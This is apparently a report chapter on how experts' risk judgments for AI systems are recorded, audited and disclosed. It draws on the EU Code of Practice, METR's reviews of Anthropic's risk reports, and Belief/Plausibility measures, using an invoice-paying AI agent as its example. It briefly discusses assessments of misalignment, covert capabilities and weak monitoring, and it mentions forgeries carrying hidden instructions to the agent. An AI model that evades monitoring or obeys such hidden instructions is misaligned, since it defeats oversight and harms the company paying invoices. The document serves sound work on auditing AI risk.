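Under Measure 3.3 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (online copy by the Future of Life Institute), companies model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". Under Measure 3.4, they estimate its probability and severity, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". Measure 3.1 lists expert panels as one of eight examples of ways to gather background information, alongside web searches and market analyses. None of these measures specifies an elicitation method, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. A company could therefore probably defend anything from a full Delphi study to a meeting of its own staff.

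California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is no more specific. Jackson and colleagues summarise it as requiring frontier model developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against them and publish the results. The law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither law would apply to the invoice company, though its agent may run on a model they cover. The European chapter's drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 providers.

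The Code has stricter requirements for records. Providers must justify their risk estimates and explain the assumptions behind them in a report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but the Code has no matching requirement for experts' answers. Providers must keep track of key decisions, but they don't have to compile the record until the AI Office asks for it. That may work for test logs, but nobody can reconstruct what an expert thought before a discussion unless the facilitator saved it at the time.

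### The record an auditor needs

An auditor should be able to follow the path from what each expert first said to the number in the final report.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Everyone invited, including those who refused or dropped out | The people who take part may differ from those who don't; only nine of the 43 experts approached joined the ransomware panel |
| The briefing and the exact questions | An odd answer may come from a misreading, as with the simulated experts' ransom payments |
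| Each expert's graph and estimates before discussion | These show how far the experts agreed before they influenced one another |
| Reasons for each answer and each revision | The auditor can tell whether somebody changed their mind because of evidence or because of the majority |
| Remaining dissent | One person may be the only one who knows about a common cause |
| Seed questions, answers and scores | The auditor can recalculate the weights and see whether one or two questions decide them |
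| Every change the facilitator made | In the tuberculosis study, the modellers restored an arrow that the panel had voted out |
| Evidence for each arrow, and for each arrow the panel rejected | A missing arrow is an assumption too |

If four panellists persuade the clerk to leave busy weeks out of the graph, an auditor who sees only the final version will find five experts in agreement. The first-round graphs and reasons will also show the auditor that the clerk drew an arrow, gave a reason that anyone could check, and then withdrew the arrow although nobody offered evidence against it.

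If the facilitator promised the experts anonymity, the record can use code names. The auditor needs the key to the code names to check for shared employers and conflicts of interest, but the clerk's manager doesn't need it.

### An entry for one arrow

This is what the record might contain for the arrow from busy week to filter misses:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter misses more forgeries in weeks with more than 300 invoices per reviewer |
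| Origin | The clerk, in a private interview; the other four experts had not considered workload |
| Mechanism | Somebody loosens the filter's settings when the queue gets long |
| Busy-week miss rate | Clerk's first estimate 50%; panel average after discussion 55%; 60% after testing |
| Evidence for | The filter missed 120 of 200 planted forgeries in ten busy weeks and 80 of 800 in 40 other weeks |
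| Evidence missing | Nobody has locked the settings to see whether the difference disappears |
| Dissent | The engineer accepts the pattern but thinks hurried staff make poor scans, which the filter can't read |
| Facilitator's changes | Replaced "month end" with "busy week"; the clerk agreed |
| Effect on the answer | Without the arrow, the company pays 1.08% of forgeries instead of 2.04% |
| Reopen if | The company changes the filter or its settings, or the filter misses fewer than 23 or more than 37 of the next 50 forgeries planted in busy weeks |
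| Version | Graph 1.3, with the agent's version and the date |

The engineer's dissent doesn't change the present estimate, because both explanations fit the 60%. It matters if the company decides to lock the settings, because the share of forgeries paid should then fall to 0.54% if the clerk is right, but will stay at 2.04% if the engineer is right. A record with only the arrow and its probabilities would omit this disagreement.

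Some missing arrows should also have an entry. The panel assumed that busy weeks don't affect the agent, and if that is wrong, the company could exceed its 3% limit.

### What METR could and could not check

The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, which evaluates AI systems, show how much an audit depends on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight numbered claims that misalignment poses little risk. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which closely resembles a panel's claim that its graph has no important arrow missing. The numbering helps a reviewer accept some claims and dispute others.

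In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument supported its conclusion and read examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked from the report alone and call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the report can find gaps in its argument but has to trust its account of what the tests found.

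Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two assessors can therefore agree on an estimate but disagree about its causes, as the clerk and the engineer do about the filter's 60% miss rate in busy weeks. If limited capability keeps the risk low, a more capable model could raise it even if every safeguard stays in place.

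METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and adds that they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

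Readers could check less of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In October, by contrast, Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but removed nothing, so readers saw the full review, although the reviewers had seen much less evidence. Even with the extra access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

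An elicitation record should keep old versions of the model and describe what changed when experts change their minds. METR did this for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in which the reviewers concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

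### Separating the builder from the auditor

Jackson and colleagues want models to be audited by organisations that didn't help to build them, so that no organisation checks its own work. They also suggest assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one. A company can satisfy the Code by giving risk assessment to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, but somebody else then has to assure the board that the assessment is adequate. In the invoice company, the finance director who bought the agent shouldn't choose the auditor or edit the audit report.

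Independence is harder to achieve when few people have the necessary skills. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict of interest.

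METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't kept it from disagreeing with Anthropic, but they don't address the point about authority. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessment team, and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis. This should help METR check claims it previously had to take on trust. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't refuse access to its government supervisor.

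### Who sees what

The Code has two levels of disclosure. The AI Office receives the full report, redacted only where national security laws require it. The public gets a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and the company can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or expose commercial secrets. Jackson and colleagues would add levels in between, so that trusted technical bodies could see detailed scenarios withheld from the public.

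Workshop participants thought a model's structure was usually safer to share than its parameters, but the invoice graph is an exception. A forger who knows that busy weeks weaken the filter can choose when to attack without knowing the 60% figure. The company could give the auditor everything, warn other users of the same filter that workload can affect it, and leave that arrow out of its public summary until it has fixed the problem. The summary should still mention that something has been left out and whether the conclusion depends on it, as METR's did.

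Companies may also hesitate to report their failures to a regulator. Workshop participants suggested that AI incident reporting could follow the example of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from the aviation industry as a neutral party.

### When to reopen the model

Under the Code, a company's report lists the foreseeable conditions that would undermine its case for going ahead, and the company has to update the report if one of them occurs. Other reasons for an update include new tools or further training for the model, a change in how people use it, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. If the company is making the change, it must update the report before releasing the change. Reports on the most capable models also need an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each new version includes a log of what changed and why.

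For the invoice company, the list might look like this:

| Event | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| The agent's maker installs a new AI model | The 30% acceptance rate, and the assumption that workload doesn't affect the agent |
| The company locks the filter's settings | The filter's miss rates, and whether the reviewer's queue gets longer |
| Another customer's agent pays a forgery that contains hidden instructions | The search for missing causes |
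| The agent gains permission to edit bank details | The question itself, which covers only forged invoices |
| More than 16 weeks in a year are busy | The 20% figure for busy weeks, and the decision |

The last limit comes from the model, which predicts that the company pays more than 3% of forgeries once busy weeks exceed 31% of the year, if the other numbers stay the same. Workshop participants generally thought that changes in the evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. But workload can grow without an event anyone would think to report, so a regular check is also useful.

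Separate limits can also miss the combined effect of several small changes. If nothing else changed, the agent's acceptance rate could rise to 44% before the company paid more than 3% of forgeries. But if busy weeks rose to 25% of the year and the acceptance rate to 37%, the company would pay 3.05% of forgeries even though neither number had crossed its own limit. The company should therefore recalculate the whole model whenever it updates a number.

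Triggers that are too sensitive waste experts' time. Even if the filter's busy-week miss rate is still 60%, the filter has about a 3% chance of failing the test in the arrow's entry. If the company checked six such numbers every quarter, it would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm a year. After a failed test, the company should first repeat the test and review that entry. The panel needs to meet again only if an arrow is in doubt or a new cause has appeared.

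### Reporting what nobody knows

Some questions have so little evidence behind them that a single probability is misleading. For example, the company may have no idea whether forgers can find out when its busy weeks fall. If forgeries arrive at random, the company pays 2.04% of them. It pays 9% if forgers send them all in busy weeks, and 0.3% if they send none then. The company can report 0.3% and 9% as bounds without estimating how forgers behave. It can also report that it would exceed its limit if more than about 31% of forgeries arrived in busy weeks.

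Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two other measures, *Belief* and *Plausibility*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is the strength of the evidence for it, which is one known star out of six sides, or 17%. Its Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, which is the four sides not known to be blank, or 67%. Someone who judged only by the three visible sides would put the probability at 33%.

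An analyst can obtain these measures by asking an expert to divide 100% between certainty that an event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). For a catastrophe, one expert might answer 25%, 75% and 0%, and another 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both answers give a probability of 25%, but the Plausibility is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second, who reports almost complete ignorance.

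The formula for probability assumes that unseen evidence would resemble the evidence already seen. If the analyst instead split the ignorance evenly, the second expert's probability would be nearly 50%. Asking for all three numbers is therefore better than working backwards from a probability.

Suppose a fraud investigator is asked whether forgers know the company's busy weeks and would send all their forgeries then, and answers 10% yes, 20% no and 70% unknown. Belief is then 10%, and Plausibility is 80% (yes plus unknown). The expected share of forgeries paid is 2.7% if Belief is used as the probability and 7.6% if Plausibility is used. The 3% limit lies between these figures, so the company shouldn't claim to be below it until it has learned more about forgers.

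Combining experts' judgments is harder. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. By the same calculation, five experts who are each 15% certain reach 56%. That would be much too high if all five had read the same report, because the calculation would count its evidence five times. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which works more like an average.

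The results also depend on how the analyst treats conflict between the experts. Suppose the two experts admit no ignorance, so the first gives a 15% probability to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and the second gives 20% and 80%. *Dempster's rule* removes the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, which makes both Belief and Plausibility 4.2%. *Yager's rule* counts the contradictions as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. When experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility may not be lower and upper bounds on the probability.

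Probabilities are also worth keeping. Analysts need them to calculate from the graph how often several safeguards fail together, and can score them with seed questions. Lohn notes that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities, so Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate. A company deciding whether to pay for extra reviewers also has to weigh their cost against an expected loss. Without a probability, it would need some other rule, such as preparing for the worst plausible case, which could justify almost any expense.

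Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The invoice company could follow this advice by reporting that it expects to pay 2.04% of forgeries if they arrive at random, that it has tested all three checks, and that it has almost no evidence about whether forgers can time their attacks.
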